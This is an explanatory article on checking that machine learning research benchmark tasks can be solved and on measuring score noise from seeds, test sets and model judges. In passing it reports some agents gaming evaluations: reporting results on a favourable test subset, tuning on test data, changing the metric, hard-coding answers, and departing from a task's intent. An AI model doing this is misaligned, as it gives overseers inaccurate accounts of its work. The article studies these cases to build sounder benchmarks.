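# Checking that machine learning research tasks can be solved, and measuring the noise in their scores

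## What a machine learning research task consists of and what can go wrong with it

A machine learning research task is a packaged problem that tests whether an AI system can do the work of a machine learning researcher or engineer. Typically, the system gets a program that trains a model badly, some data, a computer and a deadline, and must produce a better model. AI companies, universities and independent evaluators collect these tasks into fixed sets, called benchmarks, to compare systems. Safety policy is one reason for the interest in these benchmarks. Wijk, Lin and colleagues say they built *RE-Bench*, an early example from 2024, because AI developers and governments want advance warning of AI systems that can automate AI research.

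A machine learning research task consists of instructions, starting code, data, a compute budget and a grader. An agent, which is an AI system that writes and runs code, attempts the task, and the grader is a program that turns the agent's submission into a score. Before anyone can learn much from the score, the task's builders have to show that the task can be done and that a difference between two scores is larger than chance alone would produce.

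### What the agent receives and what stays hidden

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 36 tasks that run for 2 to 12 hours each. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven models on these tasks, prints the full instructions for one of them, grpo_multisource. The agent has to use GRPO to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, better at mathematics problems that come with a picture. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

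The agent receives the model, a training script, a file of reward functions (the code that sets how much credit an answer earns during training) and about 5,900 training questions on geometry, competition mathematics and charts. It may edit only the script and the reward file. It has one GPU, eight hours and no network access. It can run a quick check on 20 mathematics problems and 10 general questions about images.

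The final score comes from 100 other problems, which the agent never sees. The score is zero if the trained model's accuracy on general image questions falls by more than 10% relative to the original model, so an agent cannot succeed by improving the model's mathematics while making it much worse at other tasks.

The starting solution is the working but weak code that the agent begins with. AutoLab also has a human-written reference solution that the agent never sees. For grpo_multisource, Xu and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.20 for the starting solution and 0.65 for the reference solution.

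Tasks hide the test answers and any reference solution from the agent, which could otherwise submit the answers or copy the solution. *NatureBench* (2026), a set of 90 tasks from scientific papers, keeps the task description and data in one directory and the scoring program and reference answers in another that the agent cannot open. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) shows agents scores on development data only, and runs the agent's best version once on the test set after the agent has finished.

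Task builders differ in what they let the agent see. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the evaluation script, locked against changes, and for four of its seven tasks the official score comes from the validation data instead of a separate test set. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the agent complete code for the strongest known methods, because the assignment is to invent something better.

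Hiding the grader from the agent also makes faults in the grader harder for the builders to find. The agent usually cannot find or report them, so the builders see only a low score with no explanation.

### Why a new task needs its own proof that it can be done

Some task builders can use published research as evidence that a task can be solved. *NatureBench* takes its targets from the best results reported in its source papers, so someone has claimed to reach each target and reviewers have examined the claim. Lyu and colleagues rebuild each known method inside their own task and require it to reproduce its published score. If it falls short, they revise the set-up. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) takes research code that already works, removes part of it, and keeps the removed part as the reference.

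A task written from scratch has no such record. Nobody outside the project has solved it or run into its faults, such as a training script that needs more memory than the GPU has, or a grader that expects a file the instructions never mention. If every agent scores zero, the agents may be weak or the task may be impossible, and the scores alone can't show which. The builders can find out by running a reference solution under the same conditions as the agents. Xu and colleagues admitted a task to AutoLab only if its reference solution reliably reached the target score within the stated time and on the stated hardware.

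Setting a target for a task does not show that the target can be reached. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 long engineering tasks, gives each task a "ceiling", an estimate of what current technology can attain. Eight ceilings come from a model or a reference solution. Six are exact answers, such as solving every chess puzzle, and the rest are engineering bounds, margins added to the best known result, or targets that the task's writers picked. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that some ceilings may be out of reach. In their aircraft-design task, one attempt out of 112 reached the ceiling, which showed that it was attainable. Had that attempt gone slightly worse, the results would not have shown whether the ceiling was hard to reach or unreachable.

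Builders can also pay outsiders to attempt their tasks. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts at seven tasks from 61 experts, and 24% of the attempts matched or beat the reference solutions. This is good evidence that the tasks can be solved, since the experts worked under the same conditions as the agents, but it took more than 560 hours of skilled labour.

A task can be set without a reference solution. *Into the Unknown* (2026) consists of 15 open research problems that have none, and its graders use detailed checklists written for each problem. But when a task's result is a single number, such as a loss or an accuracy, nobody knows what a good number would be without a reference solution.

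### An invented example, and a scale for its scores

The worked numbers from here on come from one invented example, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. The agent has one hour on one GPU to train a small language model. It receives training text and a script that runs but trains the model poorly, and it submits its trained model and the script that produced it. The score is the model's validation loss, which the grader computes on text the agent has not seen.

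The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. The grader takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next, and averages these values over the text. The starting solution reaches 3.60 and the reference solution 3.40. This gap is larger than it looks, because a loss of 3.60 means that the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among 37 equally likely tokens, and 3.40 brings that down to 30. The number of equally likely tokens is called the model's perplexity, and it equals *e* raised to the power of the loss.

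The first task of Kampa and colleagues is a close real counterpart. The agent has 40 minutes on one GPU to train a model that predicts Shakespeare's text character by character, and the starting solution scores 3.438 bits per byte, another measure of prediction error. Kampa and colleagues quote a published result beside the agents' scores but warn that its set-up is not directly comparable. A reader can therefore see how much an agent improved on the starting solution, but not how much improvement is possible in 40 minutes.

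The invented task has a known score at both ends. Such known scores are anchors, and they make it possible to put any result *x* on a common scale:

anchored score = (*x* − start) / (reference − start)

A submission with a loss of 3.45 has an anchored score of (3.45 − 3.60) / (3.40 − 3.60) = (−0.15) / (−0.20) = 0.75, so the agent has covered three quarters of the distance from the starting solution to the reference. The two minus signs cancel, so the same formula works for a loss, where lower is better, and for an accuracy, where higher is better. A loss of 3.35 would score 1.25, and a loss of 3.62, which is worse than the starting solution's, would score −0.10.

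Published scales differ, so a score of 0.5 can mean getting halfway to the reference or matching it. Cole and colleagues use this formula with the ceiling in place of the reference, and clip scores to between 0 and 1, which hides any result beyond either end. Xu and colleagues do the same with their reference solutions on tasks that train models, but on tasks about speed they use a logarithmic version that gives the reference 0.5. Lyu and colleagues also place the best known method at 0.5.

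A badly chosen anchor distorts every score on the task. In AutoLab's data_select_ifeval, the agent picks up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000, and a fixed recipe then trains a model on them to follow instructions more exactly. The anchors are accuracies of 0.38 and 0.48. According to notes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote after its best run, reprinted by Li and colleagues, the model to be trained scored 0.4732 before any training, and every substantial selection of data made it worse. The agent finally submitted eight examples, enough for a single training step, which left the accuracy unchanged. This earned 0.932, exactly what the formula gives for 0.4732. An agent could therefore get nearly full marks by doing almost nothing, presumably because the lower anchor came from a model already damaged by poorly chosen data. The best score on this task was 0.95 among the 33 attempts by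 the main models that Xu and colleagues tested.

The documentation for another AutoLab task, scaling_law, is inconsistent. Xu and colleagues describe the starting solution as reaching a perplexity of about 95 and the reference about 23, but the anchors they list are 25 and 18. If the listed anchors are in use, the reference as described would score (23 − 25) / (18 − 25) = 0.29 instead of 1. The description may be out of date. One attempt scored 1.00, so the task can be solved, but it is unclear which solution that score matches.

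### Three things to repeat

Suppose an agent gets a loss of 3.45 on the example task. Whether it would get 3.45 again depends on what we repeat.

Someone checking a task can grade the same output twice, keeping the trained model and the test text fixed. For a validation loss, the two results should agree to several decimal places. They can differ more if the grader measures speed or has the model write answers with some randomness. Perfect agreement can also come from a faulty evaluation script. According to the notes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the local evaluation script had been storing old results and returning them for new models.

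Researchers could train the same solution again, using the same script but a new seed (the number that fixes a program's sequence of pseudo-random choices) and perhaps another machine. The new run starts from different random weights and uses the data in a different order, so the model and its loss end up slightly different. Scoring noise is the variation that comes from training or grading the same solution again. Xu and colleagues required this noise to be small for their reference solutions, and Lyu and colleagues require several seeds wherever it is not negligible.

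Or they could let the agent attempt the task again from the beginning. The solution itself may then change, because the agent may try another idea, make a mistake it avoided before, or stop early. This is agent variation, and it can be very large. On scaling_law, the best of three attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.42 and the average was 0.14, so the other two must have scored close to zero.

Benchmarks usually report only repeated attempts by an agent. AutoLab and *FML-bench* report three attempts per agent and task, *1GC-7RC* reports five, and *OWE-Bench* reports eight. The spread among these attempts includes scoring noise, because each new solution is also trained and graded. The agents' scores alone are not enough to separate this noise from differences between the solutions, so the builders have to run one fixed solution several times to measure it.

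### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation says how far a single result typically lies from the average. Suppose that three training runs of the reference solution give losses of 3.39, 3.40 and 3.41. The average is 3.40, and the distances from it are −0.01, 0 and 0.01. Squaring them gives 0.0001, 0 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.0002. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of runs, gives 0.0001, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.01. (The division is by 2 and not 3 because the average came from the same three numbers, which makes the distances from it a little too short.)

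The standard error estimates how far the average is likely to be from the value that infinitely many runs would give. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.01 / √3 = 0.0058. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error, but more runs do not shrink the standard deviation, because it measures how much the scores of single runs vary.

The same rule applies to test questions. In the data_select_ifeval run, the agent at first tested its models on 50 questions, which gave a standard error of about 0.07 in accuracy. A model trained on one selection of data scored 0.52, against 0.48 for the untrained model. The gap was well below the standard error, but the agent spent six rounds trying to repeat or beat it. On the full set of 541 questions, the standard error was 0.021, and the apparent gain disappeared.

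In the invented task, many past runs have shown that training the same solution with new seeds on one machine gives a standard deviation of 0.010, and that differences between machines contribute a standard deviation of 0.005. The variances of independent sources add, so a run on a randomly chosen machine has a standard deviation of √(0.010² + 0.005²) = √0.000125, or 0.0112. The start and reference are 0.20 apart, so this is 0.056 on the anchored scale. The submission that earned 0.75 could easily earn 0.70 or 0.80 if someone trained it again without changing its code.

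## Writing and running a reference solution

The anchored scores in the invented task depend on a claim that someone with one hour and one GPU can bring the validation loss down to 3.40. The builders can test this with a solvability check, in which one of them writes a reference solution, runs it under the conditions the agent will face, and submits the result to the grader as the agent would. A second person then repeats the run.

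### The check, step by step

The author starts with the files that the agent will receive and changes only what the agent is allowed to change. In the invented task, the author might correct the learning rate (the size of each training step) and use the GPU more efficiently, so that the model trains on more text in the hour. Finding these changes may take days. The check is still valid, but it shows only that a good enough script exists and runs within the hour, not that anyone could find it in that time.

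The script then runs in a fresh container, an isolated software environment with exactly the packages that the agent will have. The author's computer holds libraries, downloads and settings that the author has forgotten, and a script that relies on one of them will crash in the agent's container. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Automating ML for Science* when they turned published research code into Agent4Sci, a collection of 20 scientific benchmarks for agents. They gave each project its own environment and replaced file paths that worked on only one machine. When a newer version of a package changed the score, they fixed the package at one version and wrote down why.

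The run also has to fit the time limit. Suppose the author's script reached 3.40 in 90 minutes, and the best version that fits the 60-minute limit reaches 3.44. An agent that found this shorter version would get an anchored score of (3.44 − 3.60) / (3.40 − 3.60) = 0.80. Readers would think it had fallen a fifth short of the reference, even though it had matched the best the reference could do in an hour. The MLS-Bench software of Lyu and colleagues stops any run that exceeds its limit and treats the result as invalid, so a reference that is one minute too slow would earn nothing.

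In AutoLab, the time limit covers all of the agent's work, including reading the code and trying out changes. A reference solution that trained for 58 minutes of a 60-minute limit would pass the check but leave an agent only two minutes for everything else. Xu and colleagues chose small models and short training runs for some of their tasks so that agents could run several rounds of experiments within the limit.

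The reference solution can use less time and compute than the agent is allowed. If the limit is an hour, a script that finishes in 40 minutes is enough to show that the task can be solved. In Agent4Sci, each baseline (the published method that agents have to improve on) trains on a single H200, a large data-centre GPU, while the agents have eight H200s for 12 hours.

A reference solution run on better hardware than the agent's may not prove that the agent can solve the task, even when the running time looks right, because better hardware can make a different method possible. The published baseline for DART-Eval, a genomics benchmark, adapts a model of 494 million parameters with LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights and keeping the original ones fixed. Zhong and colleagues had a GPU with 141 GB of memory, so they retrained all the weights. The score, a correlation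 between predicted and measured values, rose from 0.515 to 0.544. If builders measured a reference this way and then gave agents a smaller GPU, the agents might be unable to reach 0.544.

A reference solution is also poor evidence if it relies on network access or data that the agent won't have. With a connection, the author could download a language model already trained on billions of words and adapt it to the invented task in a few minutes. Its loss might be far below 3.40, but that wouldn't show how low a loss an agent without a connection could reach by training on the text provided. A reference trained on an extra dataset has the same problem.

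The author's reference solution must also follow the restrictions placed on the agent. In MLS-Bench, the agent can edit only certain lines, and the software rejects a submitted model if it has too many parameters. When Lyu and colleagues removed the size limit, some agents beat the best known methods by submitting larger models. An author who ignored the limit could also use a larger model and set a score that no permitted submission would reach.

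Software can't enforce every rule, so someone has to read the reference solution and check that it respects what the task is meant to test. One MLS-Bench task is about how a robot-control model chooses its actions after training, but GPT-5.4 submitted a method that also changed the training. The experts who assessed the method objected that this went against the spirit of the task.

Builders are most tempted to use the hidden answers, since they have them at hand. Training on the grader's own text would drive the loss in the invented task towards zero, but it obviously wouldn't prove that the task can be solved. Milder uses are easier to miss. Training programs save copies of the model as they go, called checkpoints, and one of them has to be picked for submission. The published baseline for CarbonGlobe, a benchmark on forecasting carbon in forests, used the checkpoint that did best on the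 test set, and its error was 0.571. Zhong and colleagues instead picked the checkpoint using a tenth of the training data, which they had set aside, and their error was 0.604. Part of the increase may come from having less data to train on, but an agent that can't see the test set is in the same position. The best agent later cut the 0.604 error by 14.7%, to about 0.515, which showed that 0.571 was within reach. The published score alone couldn't have shown this, because its checkpoint was picked using the test set.

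Once the model is ready, the author submits it the same way an agent would, instead of copying the loss from a training log. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 research problems, and for most of them the agent submits a file of predictions. For arithmetic word problems, the file must have a single column headed "Answer" and 300 rows in the original order. Across the benchmark, more than 40% of submissions were invalid. When so many fail, builders need to know that a correct file earns a score, and they can check this by submitting a reference solution in the same way.

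The second person starts from an empty container with only the author's files and notes. This exposes steps the author did by hand and forgot to write down, and it gives a second score to compare with the author's, which may have been lucky. For each Agent4Sci project, Zhong and colleagues kept a list of changes to the original code and a report comparing their scores with the published ones. Two reviewers checked each project independently, and where they disagreed, they inspected the code and ran it again until both were satisfied.

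AutoLab also had at least two experts who had not contributed the task review it, along with an AI agent that checked its format. Besides a reliable reference and low scoring noise, Xu and colleagues required that a higher score mean better work and that the agent be unable to cheat the scoring. They rejected tasks that failed any of these requirements or sent them back for revision. Yet data_select_ifeval passed, even though its anchors give nearly full marks for leaving the model almost unchanged. Reviewers can spot a forbidden dataset by reading a solution, but they usually have to run code to find a missing package or a badly measured anchor.

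### What a successful run shows

A successful check shows that there is at least one legitimate way to reach this score. In the invented task, it shows that a solution can reach a loss of 3.40 in an hour on one GPU without breaking the rules.

A reference solution shows that a score is possible, but not how much higher a score could go. Each of the 20 benchmarks in Agent4Sci came with a baseline that Zhong and colleagues describe as the best published result, and at least one agent improved on each baseline. The gains ranged from 1.1% on a protein benchmark to 64.4% on one about electricity grids. On a task about finding cones in images of Mars, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the published object detector with another well-known one, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4.

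The check also doesn't show that the instructions are good enough for someone who did not write the task. In the invented task, the author knows which format to save the model in. If the instructions don't mention the format, the author's script will still save the model correctly, even when the second person runs it. Testing the instructions requires a solver who has only the agent's files, such as a paid expert or an agent in a pilot run.

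An early trial by Zhong and colleagues shows that a task with a known solution can still leave the agent unsure what to do. They gave an agent 12 tasks with the original papers and code. On five of them, it reported results for a favourable part of the test set, tuned its model on test data, changed the metric, or wrote final answers directly into its code. Zhong and colleagues don't attribute this to bad intent alone, because the original code often lacked a clear definition of the metric or a fixed split between training and test data, and the agent had to make those choices itself.

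The grader may also mishandle valid solutions that differ from the reference. Suppose the grader in the invented task can load only models with the same number of layers as the starting solution. A reference that keeps that number will pass, and the fault won't show until an agent submits a deeper model and gets an error.

The grader in *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) has many such rules. It scores 48 tasks in which agents try to improve published models. To catch faked results, it gives zero to code containing words such as "dummy" or "fake", and it looks for a saved model above a minimum size, set between 1 and 50 MB. An honest solution could break these rules, because programmers often call a test input "dummy" and a good model for a small table of data may take up less than a megabyte. Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often their checks reject honest work. A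 reference solution that passed would show only that the grader accepts one honest solution.

### How strong the usual evidence is

Few builders carry out the whole check, but some have evidence that goes beyond it. The best evidence comes from outsiders who solve the task from scratch within the agent's budget, as the experts hired by Wijk and colleagues did for *RE-Bench*. Those experts had only the instructions, and they had to find a solution as well as run it. The next best evidence is a reference solution that its author ran under the agent's conditions, as in AutoLab.

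A published method that the builders re-implement inside the task is usually weaker evidence that the task can be solved than a solution written for it, because they may have run the method with more time or other permissions than the agent has. But the published method has the advantage that its score is already known. Suppose a bug in the invented task scrambles a tenth of the training text. A reference solution written for the task would still beat the starting solution, and nobody would notice that its score of 3.40 should have been 3.30. A published method would score worse than it did in its paper, and the builders would look for the cause.

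Lyu and colleagues gave each of the 140 tasks in MLS-Bench at least three known methods as baselines, including the strongest they could reproduce. To admit a task, they require the region of code that the agent can edit to be just wide enough to implement every strong known method. They also require each baseline, written inside that region, to reproduce its published performance. If one doesn't, they revise the set-up.

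The region of code that an agent may edit must be narrow enough to stop the agent from raising its score by changing something other than the method under study, but wide enough to allow good methods. Reproducing the baselines shows that the region is wide enough for those methods and that the surrounding code is faithful to the original problem. It can't show that the region is wide enough for a new method, which is what the agent is asked to invent. If a good new idea needed a change even one line outside the region, the agent couldn't submit it.

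Many published experiments are too large to repeat in a benchmark. Lyu and colleagues keep the original scale where feasible and otherwise shrink the experiment as little as possible. They also require the baselines in the smaller version to rank in the same order as in the published results, because some methods help small models but not large ones. If the order changes, success in the smaller version is poor evidence about the full-sized problem.

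Checking that baselines rank in the right order is a weaker test than checking that their scores are right. The MLS-Bench task on optimizers (the algorithms that update a model's weights) has three baselines, which can finish in six orders, so a faulty set-up that ranked them at random would pass one time in six. With five baselines, it would pass one time in 120. Lyu and colleagues average over several seeds on tasks with noisy scores, which makes noise less likely to change a correct order. Their rule doesn't set a limit on how far a reproduced score can be from the published one.

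Agent4Sci similarly admitted a task only after Zhong and colleagues had rerun its published baseline and come close enough to the published score, again without specifying a margin. Three benchmarks lacked a complete training program, so the team wrote the missing part. They then used their own scores as the baselines instead of the published ones.

In both benchmarks, though, the agent is supposed to beat the baseline, and reproducing the baseline's score does not prove that this is possible. For Agent4Sci, the proof came later, when agents improved on all 20 baselines. If they had failed on one, the builders could not have known from the reproduced score whether a better one was possible.

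A score quoted from a paper is even weaker evidence that a task can be solved, because nobody has run the method inside the task. The targets in AIRS-Bench are the best published scores for its 20 problems. Lupidi and colleagues checked each score against the paper, confirmed that the metric and data split matched, and replaced the score if they found a better one. These checks catch copying mistakes and unfair comparisons, but they don't establish whether the agents could reach the targets with the resources they had. The agents had 24 hours on one H200, and the newest pretrained model stored for them dated from 2021. The target for arithmetic word problems, 94.2%, comes from a paper about getting better answers from large language models.

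The agents averaged 0.01 on that problem, on a scale where the worst attempt gets 0 and the published result gets 1. On two others, about financial questions and writing code, the average rounded to 0.00. The 14 agents, each run at least ten times, reached the target on only four of the 20 problems, which proves that those four can be solved. Whether the other 16 can be solved remains unclear. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer ones may well do better, but Lupidi and colleagues suspect that some problems needed more computing power or time.

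Agent4Sci gives an idea of how often a quoted score misleads. Zhong and colleagues compared their own scores with the published ones, and in six of the 20 cases the difference was too large to be noise. They attribute all six to differences in set-up, not to mistakes in the original papers. In two of the six, including CarbonGlobe, their score was worse than the published one, so using the published score as the target would have made the task too hard for the same method. In the other four, their score was better, so the published score would have been too easy a target.

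The largest gap was on GTPBD, a benchmark for outlining terraced fields in satellite images. The published score is 57.16, and Zhong and colleagues got 69.87 with the same method. For licensing reasons, the released test set omits images from five countries with some of the hardest terrain. An agent that reran the published code unchanged would seem to have improved on the paper's score by (69.87 − 57.16) / 57.16, or 22%.

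DeltaML-Bench has this risk because Moukpe and colleagues measure improvement with the same formula and take the baseline from the original paper. GPT-5 beat the baseline in up to 49% of its runs. This suggests many tasks can be done, but a few baselines may have been easier to beat than they looked.

Moukpe and colleagues chose their tasks by checking that training starts, which is the weakest kind of evidence that a task can be solved. They had about 380 candidates from Papers With Code, a website that matched papers with their code and results. Workers spent 15 to 20 minutes on each candidate, following its instructions to install the software, find the data and start training on one GPU. They dropped a candidate if it crashed, if the data was unavailable, or if they estimated that training would take more than 24 hours. This left 48 candidates, about one in eight.

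Even a quick check removes a lot of broken code, but a program that starts can still run out of memory an hour later or finish with a score far from the published one. A candidate task could also pass with an estimated 20 hours of training, although the agents in the experiments had only 6 or 12 hours per run. An agent might still solve such a task, for instance by finding a faster way to train, but it would not have time to repeat the published method.

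Estimates of training time can also be wrong. When Zhong and colleagues selected tasks for Agent4Sci, an AI model judged that 70 candidates met all the criteria, including that the baseline trains within six hours on one GPU. Two people rechecked the candidates and removed 30 of them, 11 because of training time.

### Tasks that nobody has solved

Requiring a reference solution seems to exclude the problems researchers care about most, the ones nobody has solved. None of the 15 open problems in *Into the Unknown* could have met the requirement. If a benchmark contains only solved problems, agents may also soon match all the references, and the scores will no longer distinguish one agent from another.

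One option is to use a weaker reference and let agents score above it. The reference only has to show that the task works and that some progress is possible. AutoLab's logarithmic scale for speed tasks allows scores above the reference. If the starting program takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 10, an agent has to get down to 1 second for full marks.

The MLS-Bench scale has room above the best baseline too. Where the metric has no natural limit, Lyu and colleagues use a curve that keeps rising but never reaches 1. Let *r* be the agent's gain over the worst baseline, divided by the best baseline's gain over it. The score then works out as

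score = (3^*r* − 1) / (3^*r* + 1)

An agent that matches the best baseline has *r* = 1 and gets (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. One that gains twice as much gets (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8, and one that gains three times as much gets 0.93. The baseline proves only that scores up to 0.5 are achievable.

Builders can also solve a smaller version of the problem. If the real task is to train a large model for a week, they can train a small one for an hour with the same code. This tests the packages, the submission route and the grader, where many faults occur. It doesn't test whether the large model fits in the GPU's memory, or whether a method that works for the small model also works for the large one.

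A third option is to replace the text in the invented task with text from a program that picks each token with known probabilities. No model can predict this text better on average than one that has learned those probabilities exactly, so the builders can calculate the lowest possible loss without training a model. If that loss is 3.30, the best possible anchored score is (3.30 − 3.60) / (3.40 − 3.60) = 1.5.

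But an answer can exist and still be very hard to find. One MLS-Bench task involves teaching a small network sparse parity, where the correct output depends on whether a few chosen input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. In one version, 8 of the 50 input bits determine the output. Anyone who knows which 8 can get every output right, but the network has to learn the rule from examples, and there are about 537 million ways to choose the bits. The planted answer proves that a perfect score exists, but someone still has to train the network to show that an agent can reach that score with the permitted method in the time allowed.

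## Variation from random seeds and finite test sets

Retraining the reference solution for the invented task with a new seed typically changes its loss by about 0.01. On tasks scored by counting correct answers, the score also varies with which test questions the builders pick and with randomness in how the trained model generates its answers. Averaging over more training runs reduces the noise from training, but not the noise from having too few test questions. Builders therefore need to know which source of noise is largest before they use compute to reduce it.

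### What a seed controls

A seed determines the sequence of random-looking numbers that a training script uses to set the model's initial weights and shuffle the training data. Many scripts also use these numbers for augmentation (random changes to the training examples, such as flipping a picture) and dropout (switching off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step). In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects what the model learns from, because the model picks its actions partly at random and learns from their results. On AutoLab's grpo_multisource, for example, a different seed would lead the model to write, and learn from, different answers to the training questions.

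These choices may change the weights only slightly at first. But the adjustment at each training step depends on the current weights, so two runs that differ slightly after one step will adjust their weights differently at the next, and the gap can widen.

Summers and Dinneen (2021) made an early measurement of this in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten categories, with every random choice held fixed. In the second run, they changed one weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (a full pass through the training data), 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. At the end of training, the networks scored 90.0% and 90.12%, but their weights were far apart.

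Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying one source and holding the others fixed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.23 when only the augmentation varied. Varying everything at once gave 0.26. If the three sources contributed independently, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23²) = 0.41. Instead, any one source is enough to make the runs diverge, and the others then add little. A builder who fixes the data order but leaves the initial weights random will therefore remove almost none of the noise.

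The result was similar for a small language model with a perplexity of about 75.5, where the standard deviation was about 0.2 whichever source varied. That is roughly 0.003 in loss, a little over a quarter of the 0.010 in the invented task.

How far runs diverge depends on when the difference arises and what the network has already learned. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, altered one copy slightly, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. Altering a single weight early in training reliably led the copies to different solutions, but the same change later did not. Pre-trained networks were far more stable than new ones, although this varied between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. Fine-tuning tasks should therefore often have less seed noise than tasks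 that train a model from scratch, but builders can't rely on this.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run, to see how much the best and worst seeds differ. Accuracies ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Doubling the training time for another 500 seeds only reduced the standard deviation to 0.20 points. Picard then fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 50 seeds each. The best and worst seeds differed by 0.37 to 0.46 points, depending on the network, which is close to the gain of about half a point that computer vision researchers often considered worth publishing.

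Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Whether the evidence supports this depends on how precisely 10,000 test pictures can measure a network's accuracy.

### The error from a finite test set

Suppose a model can answer 80% of all questions of a certain kind, and its builders test it on 1,000 of them. Each question scores 1 or 0. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the variance of one such score is *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Averaging over *n* questions divides the variance by *n*, so

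standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.16 / 1,000) = 0.0126

For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error on a 1,000-question test set is about 1.3 percentage points. The model will usually score between 77.5% and 82.5%, depending on which questions the builders happened to choose.

With 100 questions, the standard error grows to 4 points. On the 100 hidden problems of AutoLab's grpo_multisource, the reference solution's accuracy of 65% has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or 4.8 points. The starting solution scores 45 points lower, so an error of 4.8 points is about 0.11 on the anchored scale.

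Repeating a run can't reveal this error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models whose answers to a given question never change. On a set of 100 true-or-false questions, one always gets 50 right and the other 52. But the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a new set could easily reverse their ranking.

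All submissions to a task usually face the same test, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers everyone's score. Much of the error from the choice of questions therefore cancels in a comparison between two submissions that tend to fail on the same questions. It doesn't cancel when the builders estimate how well a solution would do on new questions. The same holds for the invented task, where every submission's loss is computed on the same text.

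For Picard's test set of 10,000 pictures, the formula gives √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.30 percentage points. The spread between seeds was 0.23 points, so the limited size of the test set could account for all of it.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, tested whether some seeds produce better networks than others. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each, changing only the seed, and scored every network on two halves of the test set. A better network should score higher on both halves, but the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other.

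The networks' errors on different pictures were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognised one picture and 60.7% recognised another. If the errors were fully independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% would recognise both, and 21.8% did. Independent errors on all 10,000 pictures would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs, and the actual standard deviation was 0.149. Real differences in quality between the networks therefore account for a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points.

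So Picard's lucky seeds were probably lucky only on that test set. But Jordan found exceptions that matter for agent tasks. After only four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points for test-set accuracy and 0.52 points for true accuracy. The standard deviation in true accuracy was also large when Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model prone to unstable training, and when the test pictures looked different from the training pictures. Many agent tasks have time limits that stop training long before a model has finished learning, so on those tasks some seeds may well produce better models.

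### Sampled answers and model judges

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so with the same weights it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

Wang splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from variation in the model's answers. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and has a 60% chance on each of the others, so its average score is 80%. The variance from its answers is 0 on the first half and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on the second, which averages 0.12. The expected scores of 1.0 and 0.6 are each 0.2 from the average, so the variance from the choice of questions is 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 0.16, which equals *p*(1 − *p*) for *p* = 0.8.

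On a test of 1,000 questions, variation in the model's answers gives the score a standard deviation of √(0.12 / 1,000), or 1.1 points. Averaging four answers to each question reduces this to 0.55 points. The choice of questions contributes √(0.04 / 1,000), or 0.63 points, however many answers are averaged. Wang found that, when two models were compared on the same questions, variation in their answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question can make such comparisons much more precise.

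The grader can also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. With this setting, scores from three runs of Qwen3-VL-8B on *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, had standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task measured. The benchmark's documentation warns against using these standard deviations to judge whether two models differ, because they leave out the larger error from the choice of test items.

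Some graders ask another language model to judge the answers. If the judge samples its verdicts, the same answer can get different marks. Averaging several verdicts reduces this noise, but it won't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used a judge to grade the grammar of models they had trained to reason in Greek. A bug in their software put a stray marker in front of one model's answers, which led the judge to fail correct answers. The judge had almost no randomness, so repeating the judgement would have given nearly the same wrong result each time. After they fixed the bug, an apparent loss in grammatical quality became a gain.

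### Separating training noise from evaluation noise

Suppose the builders train a solution once, evaluate the trained model *m* times on the same test, and average the results. The variance of this average from one training run to the next is

total variance = between-seed variance + evaluation variance / *m*

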